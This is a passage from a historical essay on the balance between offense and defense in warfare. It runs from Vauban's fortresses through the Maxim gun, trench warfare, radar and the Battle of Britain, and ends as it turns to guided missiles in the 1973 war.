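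Vauban also spent much of his career building and improving fortresses. He added outworks so that attackers had to take one position after another, and he helped plan a double line of fortified places on France's northern border. The double line made it harder for an enemy to capture enough fortresses to invade France, even though his siege methods had made each one easier to take. Besiegers had no weapon that could do most of the work of a siege until 1784, when Henry Shrapnel developed an exploding shell that could kill the gunners on a bastion from a distance.

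### Was 1525–1650 offensive or defensive?

In Levy's survey, historians disagreed about this period more than about the periods before and after it. The main evidence that the period favored defense comes from its sieges. *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* describes wars that became strings of long sieges, lasted for years and often settled little. Spain's Army of Flanders, arguably the best in Europe, fought the Dutch on and off for eighty years and largely failed to subdue them.

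Nearly all the sieges in the table ended with the attackers getting in, but slow sieges still helped the defense because an invader usually needed to take many towns. Taking ten towns would require fifty days of bombardment at the pace of Blaye and seven and a half years at the pace of Breda, and the attacker would have to pay its army throughout. The Spanish crown went bankrupt eight times between 1557 and 1653, mainly because of military spending.

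Battles in the open support the other side. Parker describes how field armies grew in the 1540s and how infantry learned in the 1590s to fire muskets in volleys. One rank fired and moved to the back to reload while the next took its place. At Breitenfeld in 1631, volley fire helped King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden defeat a Catholic army. At Lützen the next year, both sides used it, and more than 6,000 men died in a few hours. By then, Gustavus had advanced a long way into Germany in only two years.

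These battles show that armies had become better at killing each other, but not that attacking had become easier, since volleys also helped troops who were standing still. At Nieuwpoort in 1600, the Dutch drove off the enemy with volleys but still had to retreat, and fought no more land battles for decades. Gustavus spent more than a year securing fortresses before he moved south, partly to protect his supplies. He was killed at Lützen, and the war continued for another sixteen years.

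Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to measure success in battle or the conquest of territory. Armies won dramatic victories in battle but were held up by fortified towns. Geography also matters, since the Low Countries were full of bastioned towns and armies could move more freely where such fortresses were rare. Judged by how hard it was to take and hold territory, the period favored defense where the new fortresses were common. The evidence that offense had the advantage is stronger elsewhere, but even there it comes mostly from battles.

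### Did guns build empires and large states?

Parker is the best-known defender of the idea that a "military revolution" helped Europeans dominate much of the world. He notes that western European states claimed less than a tenth of the world's habitable land in 1500 and just over a third by 1775. He attributes much of this expansion to heavy guns, artillery fortresses, sailing warships, massed musket fire and the ability to combine them.

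Critics have disputed the timing of the military revolution and the concept's focus on Europe. Jeremy Black put the major changes either in the Middle Ages or after 1660, and Rogers's evidence from the 1420s and 1430s supports an early date for artillery. Parker now describes several bursts of change separated by slower periods, which answers much of the objection about timing. *What Military Revolution?* (Jacob 2022) argues for revising or even abandoning the concept because it dates from a time when historians paid little attention to developments outside Europe.

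The geographical objection is harder to answer. Parker describes Ottoman troops firing muskets in ranks in the 1590s and Chinese manuals teaching similar methods a few decades later. He replies that only the Dutch version led to Lützen. He may be right about the origin of European volley fire, but that doesn't show that volleys won overseas empires. Parker's list of European gains by 1775 includes Siberia, most of the Americas and parts of South Asia, but not China or the Ottoman heartland, where armies had comparable weapons. Guns probably helped Europeans most against people who lacked them. Political divisions and disease also helped, especially in the Americas.

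The argument about large states is stronger, though it combines two mechanisms. Heavy guns let kings destroy the castles of rebellious nobles. Then the new fortresses made defense so expensive that small states struggled to pay for it. *War and the Birth of the Nation State* (Bean, 1973) was an early attempt to explain the rise of the nation-state through war, including the pressure that new military technology put on governments to raise taxes. Gennaioli and Voth argue in *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2012) that the effect depended on how much war cost and how divided a country already was. Europe had hundreds of small states in 1500, but they count only a handful of powerful, centralized ones by 1800.

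Mangini and Petroff tested the second mechanism with data on fortifications in more than 6,000 European cities. They argue that cities in an alliance were tempted to let others pay for defense, whereas a central government could tax all of them and fortify the border. Consistent with this argument, artillery-resistant walls were more common near borders, while earlier walls were spread more evenly. Before gunpowder became important, cities near limestone, a key building material, were more likely to build walls. This difference later disappeared, which suggests that strategy had begun to matter more than local building costs.

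The results fit the theory but can't establish that fortification costs created large states, because governments that had grown for other reasons would also have fortified their borders. Scott Abramson, whose data on borders the study uses, objects that many small states survived long after 1648. Mangini and Petroff reply that cities rich enough to pay for modern walls could stay independent for longer. The Dutch Republic is also hard for the theory to explain, since it held off Spain even though it was partly a league of quarreling cities (Delft stopped The Hague from building walls).

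A city could run out of money even when its walls worked. Antwerp began modernizing its defenses in 1542, and the cost permanently strained its finances. Siena built new walls in 1553 to protect itself from Florence, but then could not afford enough soldiers to defend them. The siege was in its second year by the spring of 1555, and hunger and terror defeated the city after cannon had failed, as Welsh describes. Mangini and Petroff are therefore wrong to say that Siena surrendered quickly. Trevor Dupuy's claim that fortifications had never weakened a defense, reported in The Dupuy Institute's *Dupuy’s Verities*, is more plausible for an army that already has its fortifications than for a city that must pay for both walls and soldiers.

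## The machine gun in colonial conquest and in the trenches

Musketeers kept up steady fire by taking turns to shoot in volleys. The Maxim gun, which Hiram Maxim invented in 1884, kept up steady fire with one barrel and a crew of about four. In the 1890s, small forces under European officers, armed with Maxims, conquered large territories in Africa. From 1914 to 1918, the German army used a version of the same gun to stop repeated Allied attacks in France.

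In Africa, the invaders mostly fired the machine gun from behind wagons or thorn fences at people who were charging them. The gun therefore favored the defender in battle, as it did in the trenches, but in Africa that defender was the side attacking in the war.

### What the gun did

The force of each shot worked the gun's mechanism, whereas on earlier machine guns, such as the Gatling and the Gardner, the gunner had to turn a crank. When a cartridge fired, the barrel and the block that closed it recoiled together a short distance. Then the jointed arm holding the block shut bent like a knee, and the block continued backward alone. As it moved, it pulled the empty case from the barrel and a new cartridge from a cloth belt, and it stretched a spring. The spring drove the block forward with the new cartridge, and the cycle repeated for as long as the gunner held the trigger. A jacket of water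 cooled the barrel.

A Maxim could fire 550 to 600 rounds a minute. A soldier with a single-shot Martini-Henry rifle fired about 12, so one gun could match 45 to 50 riflemen. British regulars in 1914 had faster rifles and fired about 15 aimed shots a minute, so one gun could match about 40 of them. Gunners could not keep up the full rate for long, since a 250-round belt ran out in less than half a minute.

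### Invaders on the defensive

In October 1893, two columns of Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company invaded the Ndebele kingdom, in what is now Zimbabwe. Zimbabwe Field Guide's *The Battle of Shangani* lists 672 white men and about 1,000 Shona in the columns, with five Maxims and several other guns. After crossing the Shangani River on 24 October, they formed their 36 wagons into a makeshift fort, called a laager, and cleared the bush for 100 yards around it.

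Between 4,000 and 5,000 Ndebele surrounded them that night. The warriors planned to creep close in the dark and rush in with spears, but the company's signal rockets alarmed them and they postponed the attack. Before dawn they ran into some Shona fetching water, who raised the alarm. Most of the Ndebele then fired from the bush. One regiment walked down an open slope and sat down to shoot, but two or three Maxims and about 200 rifles drove it back.

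Estimates of the Ndebele dead run as high as 1,500, which seems too many for warriors who fought mostly from cover and left in good order. The company lost at most four white soldiers. Its Shona allies, who had slept outside the laager, lost far more. A sergeant-major thought the Ndebele had killed 50 or 60 of them, and witnesses said the company's own fire had killed another 7 to 40.

The Maxims mattered more a week later at Bembesi, where two royal regiments with about 1,400 young warriors charged across 400 yards of open ground at midday. They faced 150 riflemen, a Maxim and two older machine guns. According to Zimbabwe Field Guide's *Battle of Bembesi*, the company then moved three more Maxims to that side. In theory, the riflemen could fire 1,800 rounds a minute and the four Maxims at least 2,200, so the Maxims more than doubled the fire at the point of attack. The warriors rallied at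 least three times and came within 110 yards, but 500 to 600 of them were killed or wounded. Four of the company's white soldiers died.

Sir John Willoughby, who was with the columns, doubted that rifles alone would have stopped the charge. The columns used 8,600 Martini-Henry cartridges that day. If that count includes rounds fired by the five Maxims, which could take the same cartridge, the guns could have fired at full rate for at most about three minutes of the forty-minute fight.

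The Ndebele king, Lobengula, had ordered his army to attack at river crossings instead. According to Ndebele testimony in the Zimbabwe Field Guide, he told the survivors that they should have known how dangerous it was to attack a laager. In December, about 3,000 of his warriors caught a company patrol of 37 men that had no wagons or Maxims, and killed 34 of them. The result fits his advice, though such a small patrol would have been in trouble anywhere.

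Herbert Kitchener's invasion of Sudan in 1898 followed the same pattern on a larger scale. His opponents were the Mahdists, whose Islamic state had driven out the Egyptian government in the 1880s. Kitchener's army waited outside Omdurman with its back to the Nile, behind a thorn fence and shallow trenches. On 2 September, the Mahdists charged across an open plain into the fire of artillery, gunboats, rifles and about 40 Maxims. About 12,000 of them were killed and 13,000 wounded. Kitchener's army had 48 dead, including 21 who died when a British cavalry regiment charged a Mahdist force without having seen most of it.

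| Battle | How the European-led force fought | Its strength and dead | Its opponents' strength and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shangani, 1893 | From a laager | About 1,700; up to 4 white soldiers and dozens of Shona dead | 4,000–5,000; dead uncertain |
| Bembesi, 1893 | From a laager | 672 white men and an unknown number of Shona; 4 white soldiers dead | More than 5,000; 500–600 killed and wounded |
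| Adwa, 1896 | In separated brigades on the march | 14,500–17,800; about 6,000 dead | 73,000–100,000; 3,900–7,000 dead |
| Omdurman, 1898 | Mostly from a prepared line | 25,800; 48 dead | 35,000–50,000; about 12,000 dead |

### Rifles, railways and allies

Adwa was the major exception among these colonial battles. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from Europe, including from Italy. In January 1896, about 1,300 soldiers in an unfinished Italian fort at Mekelle held off an Ethiopian army of about 27,000 for two weeks and killed about 600 Ethiopians. The garrison gave up the fort after the Ethiopians cut off its water. The Italian commander, Oreste Baratieri, then left a strong defensive position and advanced on Adwa by night with poor maps. His brigades lost touch with one another, and on 1 March the Ethiopians attacked them separately.

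Modern weapons were part of the reason Ethiopia won, but Menelik also had at least four times as many soldiers as the Italians. Kitchener's opponents outnumbered him too, though by a smaller margin, and they lost with few rifles as good as his. Together the two battles suggest that colonial armies owed much of their success to better weapons, an advantage their opponents could remove by buying the same ones.

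Much of that gap came from rifles, which had produced one-sided victories before the Maxim existed. In 1868, a British force of 13,000 marched to the Ethiopian fortress of Magdala, killed about 700 defenders and lost two men. At Abu Klea in Sudan in 1885, a British force lost 74 men but drove off the Mahdists even though its hand-cranked Gardner gun jammed.

An invading army also had to reach the battlefield in good health. Quinine made malaria much less deadly to Europeans. Kitchener built a railway across the desert to carry supplies, and gunboats in sections, past stretches of the Nile that ships could not use. His army had 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers and 8,200 British troops. In the Ndebele war, the company had Shona allies and about 1,000 Tswana allies. The Maxim helped small forces survive attacks by much larger ones, but rifles, transport, medicine and local allies probably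 did more to make conquest possible.

### How trenches stopped an attack

By late 1914, both sides on the Western Front had machine guns, fast-firing rifles and modern artillery, and both had dug in. Attackers then had to get through several kinds of defense in turn.

Attackers first had to cross the open ground between the trenches, which was often a few hundred yards wide. Defenders placed machine guns to fire across the front from the side, as the guns in a bastion had done, so one burst could hit many men in a line. The German version of the Maxim weighed 69 kilograms with its mount. A crew could shelter with it underground and carry it up the steps when the shelling stopped, but attackers could hardly bring one with them.

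Belts of barbed wire held the attackers under this fire. Artillery could cut the wire, but early in the war this often took days of shelling, so the defenders knew where to send more troops. The shelling also broke up the ground the attackers had to cross.

Troops who captured the first trench faced a second and a third. The defenders' artillery shelled the ground behind the attackers to keep reinforcements and ammunition from reaching them. Shells cut telephone wires, so a general might not learn for hours where his troops had broken through.

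Defenders could bring up reserves by rail. Suppose a reserve force is 60 miles away and takes eight hours to board its trains. At 15 miles an hour, it arrives twelve hours after the order. Attackers walking over cratered ground under fire might gain only two or three miles in that time, and their heavy guns would not yet have caught up. The defenders could close the gap in their line before the attackers widened it.

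Artillery killed more soldiers than machine guns did. In British statistics covering more than 200,000 wounds, shells and mortar bombs caused about 59% and bullets 39%. These figures cover men who reached medical care, so they may understate the effect of bullets if machine guns killed more people outright. Still, much of the machine gun's effect came from forcing armies into trenches, where artillery caused most of the deaths.

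On 1 July 1916, the British attacked near the River Somme after firing about 1.5 million shells over the previous week. Many of the shells were of a type that did little damage to deep dugouts, and others failed to explode. The barbed wire was still intact in many places, and German crews reached their machine guns before the attackers reached the trenches. By the end of the day, the British had 57,470 casualties, including 19,240 dead, while the Germans facing them had perhaps 10,000 to 12,000 casualties.

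The attack succeeded at the southern end of the British line, where British troops took the villages of Mametz and Montauban and the French beside them took nearly all their objectives. The French had more heavy guns per mile of front than the British. The difference suggests that good artillery support could get attackers into the first trenches as early as 1916. Advancing farther was harder, and by November the Allies had gained only about six miles.

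### How armies began to move again in 1918

Gunners had usually fired trial shots before an attack to see where their shells landed, which gave the attack away. By late 1917, they could calculate their aim from accurate maps, the weather and the known wear of each gun. They located enemy guns by comparing when the sound of firing reached microphones at several points along the front. An army could now hide its plans until the bombardment began.

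On 21 March 1918, about 6,600 German guns bombarded the British for only about five hours. The Germans aimed much of the fire at artillery, headquarters and telephone exchanges, and used gas to keep British gun crews from working. Small groups of infantry with light machine guns, grenades and flamethrowers then advanced through the fog. They went around the strongest positions, left them for the troops behind to surround, and kept moving toward the British guns. These infiltration tactics produced the long advance that Biddle credited to force employment.

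The Germans still did not win the war. They had to walk across the wrecked Somme battlefield, and their guns and supplies fell behind, while the Allies brought up reserves by rail and road. By the time the offensive ended on 5 April, the Germans had suffered about 240,000 casualties. The new tactics could get troops through the trenches, but the attackers moved more slowly than the defenders' reserves.

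In August, the Allies found a partial solution to this. At Amiens on the 8th, about 2,000 guns opened fire without trial shots, and infantry advanced about seven miles that day behind more than 500 tanks. When the advance slowed over the next few days, the Allies stopped and attacked somewhere else. By repeating this along the front, they forced the Germans to keep moving their reserves. The new tactics succeeded partly because the Germans were short of men and food by then and large numbers of American troops were arriving.

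### Did leaders in 1914 misjudge the balance?

*The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) popularized its title phrase as a name for the faith in attack that leaders held before 1914. Van Evera found that every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913. He also argued that their leaders had largely overlooked the lessons of recent wars, including the Boer War, in which entrenched riflemen had stopped British attacks. France's chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, said his army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive".

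Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, claimed to prove mathematically that better firearms helped attackers. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference is 10,000. But faster fire also lets the defenders shoot more times while the attackers cross open ground. If the crossing takes three minutes and one in twenty of the defenders' shots hits, the defenders hit 150 men at one shot a minute. At ten, they hit 1,500, or three-quarters of the attackers. The attackers also fire more bullets, but a smaller share hit because the defenders are mostly below ground.

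Others, including British and French officers, thought morale would carry attackers through the fire. The German writer Friedrich von Bernhardi accepted that defense was the stronger form of fighting, but he still thought attack had a large advantage in war as a whole. He was right that one side could have the advantage in combat and the other in the wider war, as in Africa, but wrong to expect the wider war in France to favor attack.

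Van Evera argued that these beliefs created an incentive to strike first and made Germany more afraid of falling behind. The Strategy Bridge's *A Re-Examination of the Schlieffen Plan* notes that Russia was due to enlarge its army by 40% by 1917. A government can tolerate a neighbor's growing army more easily if it expects defense to be strong than if it expects to lose any war it does not start soon.

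The political scientist Jack Snyder also thought that the technology should have kept Europe stable. In *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, Snyder (1984) argued that offensive doctrines had still made states insecure. In *The Ideology of the Offensive*, Snyder (1989) traced these doctrines partly to armies' needs as organizations. Plans for attack helped generals justify larger budgets and gain more freedom from civilian control. Such plans also let an army choose how a war would begin, which made detailed planning easier.

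Sagan (1986), in *1914 Revisited*, replied that governments had good political reasons to plan attacks. Russia could not protect Serbia by staying behind its own border, so it had to be able to attack Austria-Hungary. Germany had to threaten Russia to protect Austria-Hungary, and France had to threaten Germany to protect Russia. Sagan argued that defensive doctrines would have given governments less reason to strike first but would have left their allies exposed. France adopted a defensive strategy between the wars, and in 1938 and 1939 it could do little for its allies in Eastern Europe.

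Sagan also thought that Germany's plan had been reasonable. It sent most of the army through Belgium to avoid the French forts, and in September 1914 German troops came close to Paris. He blamed the failure mainly on the German chief of staff, who had moved troops to defend Alsace-Lorraine. But the French had also moved troops toward Paris by rail while the Germans marched there on foot. This advantage in moving troops, which later stopped attacks on the trenches, was already helping the defender in the first weeks of the war.

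The Russian invasion of East Prussia in August 1914 is better evidence for Sagan. It ended in a disastrous defeat at Tannenberg, but it still helped Russia's ally France, because the Germans had sent two army corps east to meet it and those troops missed the battle near Paris. Van Evera later acknowledged that states sometimes need offensive forces to defend their allies. Sagan's argument explains why governments wanted to be able to attack, but it doesn't explain as well why so many leaders expected to win quickly.

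### Deadlier weapons and lower casualty rates

Armies eventually adapted to machine guns and artillery partly by spreading out. Trevor Dupuy studied such adaptation over a much longer period, beginning with work for the U.S. Army in 1964. The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* reports his finding that weapons had become far more lethal, especially since the mid-nineteenth century, while the average share of an army killed or wounded in a day of battle had generally fallen since 1600, with exceptions in the nineteenth century. Dupuy concluded that this share fell mainly because soldiers had changed how they fought.

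Chris Lawrence, the institute's president, looked more closely at when armies dispersed and tentatively concluded that firepower had little effect on how far they spread out before 1815. Dispersion then roughly kept pace with firepower until about 1920, and by the Second World War it had outpaced firepower. This fits the history of the machine gun, which was most deadly to people who advanced close together across open ground.

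Battles also became longer, so a falling daily rate does not mean that wars became less deadly. An army that loses 15% of its soldiers in a one-day battle has a much higher daily rate than one that loses 1% a day for a month, but the second army loses about a quarter of its soldiers. Dupuy's averages combine attackers and defenders, so they show that armies adapted to new weapons but not which side gained more. Dispersion protects only people who can spread out, which is much easier for soldiers in open country than for the population of a city.

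## Bombers and radar: early warning against surprise

By 1918, aircraft could bomb a city without first defeating the army in front of it. The Italian general Giulio Douhet thought this had given attack a lasting advantage. In *The Command of the Air* (1921, reissued 2019), he argued that aircraft were too fast and the sky too large for defenders to stop a determined force of bombers. He said a country could protect itself from bombing "by attacking," and he compared an air force to cavalry, whose best defense is to charge.

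Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister then in the cabinet, told the House of Commons in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through," in a speech published as *A Fear for the Future* (1932). He asked members to imagine fighters searching 100 cubic miles of cloud for bombers at 20,000 feet. That is a block of sky five miles long, five miles wide and four miles high, and it would take about thirty such blocks to cover London and its suburbs.

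Baldwin concluded that a country could save itself only by killing the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed its own. If he was right, both sides had a very strong incentive to strike first. He wanted governments to consider abolishing air forces, but he saw that airliners could be turned into bombers, so civil aviation would need controls too. Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019) found that British newspapers did not quote his phrase widely in the 1930s, and it is more famous now than it was then.

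### The casualty forecasts

British officials had been trying to estimate the danger since the early 1920s. *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of the official history of the war on the home front, traces their method to the German raids of the First World War. About 300 tons of bombs had caused 4,820 casualties in Britain, or 16 per ton. In London, the rate was 52 per ton at night and 121 by day. In 1924, the Air Staff, which planned for the Royal Air Force (RAF), estimated 50 casualties per ton in crowded cities, a third of them deaths.

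Officials then multiplied this figure by the tonnage they thought an enemy could drop. The worst raid of the First World War had dropped three tons on London. The Air Staff's estimate for a single day was 100 tons in 1924, 150 in 1934 and 644 in 1937. According to *The Expected Consequences*, another chapter of the same history, a committee assumed in 1937 that an attack would last sixty days and estimated that it could kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At 50 casualties per ton, this toll implies about 600 tons a day.

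By then, most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 casualties per ton had come from. Reports from the Spanish Civil War seemed to support it. In March 1938, 42 tons of bombs had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona, so the Air Raid Precautions Department raised its figure to 72. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office considered mass burials, because coffins would have taken 20 million square feet of timber a month. A group of psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties could outnumber physical ones by three to one.

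About 60,000 British civilians died in air attacks during the whole war, a tenth of the deaths forecast for sixty days. *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of the history, estimates that about 71,000 metric tons of bombs fell on the country, roughly twice the total implied by the 1937 forecast, though over a much longer period. The largest error was therefore in the number of deaths per ton. In night raids on large cities, a ton of high explosive killed four or five people, while planners had expected 17 or so.

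According to the history, part of this error came from thin evidence from 1917–18 and a lack of research into what high explosive did to people. Shelters and evacuation also saved lives. Officials had underestimated how many people would lose their homes, and thirty-five were bombed out for every one killed.

Radar explains little of the gap between forecast and outcome, because most of the deaths in 1940–41 came at night, when British fighters could rarely find the bombers. The forecast was more reasonable as a warning of what bombing could eventually do. Historians estimate that Allied bombing killed about 350,000 to 600,000 German civilians, although that took years of attacks and well over a million tons of bombs.

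### Why fighters could not find bombers

Baldwin's claim about interception was sounder than the casualty forecasts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Threat* points out that he was right in 1932, when no effective defense existed. Observers could see or hear bombers only once they were close. A German bomber of 1940 flew at about 250 miles an hour and could cover the 60 miles from the coast to London in less than 15 minutes. A fighter at readiness took up to five minutes to take off and perhaps ten more to reach 20,000 feet, and its pilot then had to find the bombers.

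The alternative to early warning was to keep fighters in the air all day, which wasted most of them. On 11 August 1940, the RAF had 620 serviceable Hurricanes and Spitfires, its main fighters. If each could patrol for a quarter of the daylight hours, only about 155 would have been in the air at any moment, scattered around the country, and many would have been short of fuel when the bombers came. With enough warning, nearly all 620 could wait on the ground with full tanks and take off when needed. Early warning could therefore be worth as much as having several times as many fighters.

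Radar provided the warning by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes from aircraft. British scientists demonstrated the principle in February 1935. In March 1936, a member of Parliament asked Baldwin, who was prime minister again, whether new methods had disproved his statement about bombers. Baldwin reported "valuable progress" but would not say what it was, according to UK Parliament's *Air Defence*.

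### The British system of 1940

Sir Hugh Dowding, who led the RAF's Fighter Command, described the system in his official despatch, *The Battle of Britain* (1946). The main radar stations stood about 30 miles apart along the coast and on average detected aircraft 80 miles away, which gave about 19 minutes' warning of a bomber flying at 250 miles an hour. They missed aircraft below 1,000 feet, so smaller stations with a range of about 30 miles covered lower altitudes. Inland, the Observer Corps had to track raiders by eye and ear.

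Radar stations telephoned their reports to a "filter room" at Fighter Command headquarters. Staff there removed surplus reports and identified British aircraft, a task Dowding considered their hardest and most important. They passed the resulting tracks to operations rooms, where plotters marked them with counters on a large map. The counters came in three colors, one for each five-minute period, and plotters took them away after 15 minutes so that nobody would act on an old position.

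Regional commanders decided which sector should meet a raid and how many fighters to send. The sector commander then chose the squadrons and directed them by radio. To show him where his own fighters were, some of them transmitted a signal for 15 seconds in every minute, and ground stations in different places took bearings on the signal to locate them. With the tracks of both fighters and bombers on the map, he could tell a pilot what course to fly to meet the bombers. In daylight, the pilot had to search for the bombers only over the last few miles.

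The system had taken about four years to build, and it still made large errors. Dowding wrote that radar estimates of a formation's size could be wrong by 300 or 400%. Over the Channel, warnings were often too short for more than a few fighters to arrive in time. Warnings could also do harm. The RAF's official history describes a night in June 1940 when everyone south of a line from Hull to Liverpool was under an air-raid warning, although only Bristol faced more than one or two aircraft. The alarms reduced production more than the bombs did, so officials began to sound the sirens less often and accepted that a few bombs would fall without warning.

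### Who lost more in the Battle of Britain

The Germans planned to destroy the RAF in a few weeks so that they could invade Britain. In August 1940 they had about 1,000 long-range bombers, 250 dive-bombers and 1,000 fighters ready. Early warning made it harder for them to catch British fighters on the ground, the way they had caught other air forces.

Between 10 July and 31 October, the RAF claimed to have destroyed 2,692 German aircraft. German records opened after the war showed 1,733 lost and 643 damaged, as Devitt (2020) reports in *Citizen Airman 2*. The RAF lost 1,250 aircraft, including 1,017 fighters, according to NZHistory. The Germans therefore lost about 1.7 aircraft for each fighter the British lost. Fighter Command had 449 aircrew killed in battle (*Numbers of Pilots and Other Aircrew of Fighter Command*), and more than 700 men of Bomber Command died in the same period.

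Dowding called radar a vital factor, but it was one of several. British pilots who parachuted to safety could return to their squadrons, while most Germans who came down in England became prisoners. British factories built 496 fighters in July, against 329 planned. Germany also had good radar in 1940 but no comparable system for directing fighters, so organization mattered as well as equipment. Dowding also objected to later accounts that made the victory look comfortable. Britain was running short of trained pilots, and most of his squadrons had become fit only to fight unescorted bombers.

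### Night raids and jamming

As their losses in daylight raids rose, the Germans turned to bombing at night, when the system worked badly because the long-range radar stations faced the sea and observers inland could only listen for aircraft. Douglas (1948), in *Air Operations by Fighter Command from 25th November 1940*, reports that in two months that autumn the defenses claimed to have destroyed 79 night bombers, about 0.5% of the estimated German sorties (individual flights). Sir Sholto Douglas, who had succeeded Dowding, saw that such losses would not deter the Germans. On 14 November, nearly 500 aircraft attacked Coventry and killed 380 people, and British gunners claimed two of the aircraft.

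The Germans found their targets by following radio beams, so the British jammed or distorted the beams to send the bombers off course. Douglas thought that, until March 1941, this helped as much as any other defense. Anti-aircraft guns helped too, even when they missed. Dowding noted that on some nights up to 60% of the bombers approaching London from the south turned back and dropped their bombs in open country or on the edge of the defended area.

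To shoot down more bombers, the British needed radar that worked over land and radar small enough to fit in a fighter. The airborne sets had a range of about three miles, so a controller on the ground first had to guide the fighter close to its target. Early in 1941, new ground stations let the controller watch the bomber and the fighter on the same screen. In March, fighters claimed 22 night bombers. On the night of 10 May, the defenses claimed 28 aircraft out of more than 500, or about 5%.

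That was probably an overestimate. If the claims were as inflated as the RAF's claims in the Battle of Britain, the true figure was closer to 3.5%. Douglas admitted that the losses had not been enough to stop the offensive, which ended mainly because Germany moved its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union. He believed that his fighters would soon have stopped it anyway, but this was never tested.

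### The Allied offensive and the escort fighter

By 1943, Germany was the defender, with its own network of radar and fighters directed from the ground. In July, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped bundles of metal strips that filled German radar screens with false echoes, and only 12 of 791 aircraft failed to return. Within months, the Germans adapted by giving their night fighters more freedom to hunt and fitting them with radar that the strips did not affect. When the British attacked Nuremberg in March 1944, they lost 95 of 795 bombers.

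The Americans attacked by day, expecting heavily armed bombers in close formation to protect themselves. But German fighters waited until the short-range escorts had turned for home and then attacked in large numbers. The Americans lost 60 of 376 bombers over Schweinfurt and Regensburg on 17 August 1943, and 60 of 291 over Schweinfurt on 14 October. They then stopped sending bombers deep into Germany without escorts.

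The P-51 Mustang, a fighter that could carry extra fuel in tanks dropped during flight, changed this. By March 1944, Mustangs were escorting bombers to Berlin. On 6 March, the Americans still lost 69 bombers there, nearly a tenth of the force, but they returned two days later. Commanders had also let many escorts leave the bombers to hunt German fighters. German radar still detected the raids, but with each interception Germany now lost pilots it could not replace. By summer, the Americans were losing fewer than 2% of their bombers on a typical raid.

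The attackers had recovered without defeating the radar, because the value of early warning depends on the fighters available to respond. Heavy bombing then did much of the damage to industry that its advocates had promised, though years later than they had expected. The Bomber Command Museum of Canada credits British and American bombers with eventually destroying 95% of Germany's fuel capacity.

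### What it cost to get through

Even in the worst of these raids, about four bombers in five came home. In that sense Baldwin was right, but an air force had to send the same crews again and again. If the air force loses a share p of its bombers on each raid, a crew's chance of surviving n raids is (1 − p)ⁿ. American crews initially had to fly 25 missions, so the last column shows their chance of surviving all 25 at each loss rate.

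| Raid or period | Share of bombers lost | Chance of surviving 25 raids |
|---|---|---|
| German night raids, autumn 1940 (claimed) | 0.5% | 88% |
| Hamburg, 24–25 July 1943 | 1.5% | 68% |
| London, 10 May 1941 (claimed) | About 5% | 28% |
| Nuremberg, 30–31 March 1944 | 12% | 4% |
| Schweinfurt and Regensburg, 17 August 1943 | 16% | 1% |
| Schweinfurt, 14 October 1943 | 21% | 0.3% |

Most raids were much less dangerous than Schweinfurt, so no crew faced that level of danger 25 times. Even so, about 55,500 of the roughly 125,000 men who flew with RAF Bomber Command died.

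If a bomber's loss rate per raid is p, it lasts 1/p raids on average, including the one it doesn't return from. That is 200 raids at a loss rate of 0.5%, but only 10 at 10%. An air force that sends 1,000 bombers every second night must replace 75 a month at the lower rate and 1,500 at the higher one. German factories built fewer than 300 bombers a month in 1940. A defense that stops one bomber in ten on each raid can therefore end a campaign, even though the other nine reach their targets.

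The same defense fails nine times out of ten against a single aircraft carrying a nuclear bomb, and the attacker may not need to attack again. Suppose a much better defense stops each bomber 90% of the time, and an enemy sends ten with nuclear bombs. If the interceptions are independent, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Raising that chance to 90% would require stopping each bomber about 99% of the time.

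Assuming that the defense's chances of stopping each bomber are independent is also optimistic. The metal strips dropped over Hamburg disrupted radar across the whole defense on the same night, and a similar surprise could let all ten bombers through.

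## Guided weapons and drones since 1973: finding against hiding

Second World War bombers had to return to the same targets partly because most of their bombs missed. In 1941, a British study of photographs taken during night raids found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. A guided weapon corrects its course after launch. An operator may steer it by wire or radio, or it may steer itself toward heat, a radar signal, a spot of laser light or a set of coordinates. By the early 1970s, armies had enough guided weapons to change how they fought.

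### What guidance changes

Suppose an unguided shell has a 2% chance of destroying a distant tank, and a guided missile has an 80% chance. Destroying the tank takes an average of 50 shells or 1.25 missiles, so using missiles is cheaper as long as a missile costs less than 40 times as much as a shell.

Guidance also makes hiding more valuable. Suppose an enemy spots 50 tanks in a force of 100 and has time to fire five shells at each. Each spotted tank has about a 10% chance of being destroyed, so the force loses about five. Camouflage that halves the number spotted saves two or three tanks. If the enemy instead fires one guided missile at each spotted tank, the force loses 40 without camouflage, and the same camouflage saves 20.

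The American general William DePuy summed up the new conditions as "what we see we can hit; what we hit we can kill". Calcara, Gilli and colleagues quote him in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) and argue that air warfare since the 1960s has been a contest between hiders and finders, in which each side tries to detect the other without exposing itself.

The contest between finding and hiding sometimes favors the defender and sometimes the attacker. Defending troops can dig in and keep still, while attackers have to move, which makes them easier to see. But air defenses reveal their position when they switch on a radar, and a bridge or a refinery can't be hidden.

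### The missiles of 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in territory Israel had captured in 1967. Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal in small boats, carrying rocket launchers and Saggers, Soviet anti-tank missiles that an operator steered through a thin wire. Other troops fired Saggers from earth mounds on the Egyptian bank, and dozens of anti-aircraft missile units protected the crossing.

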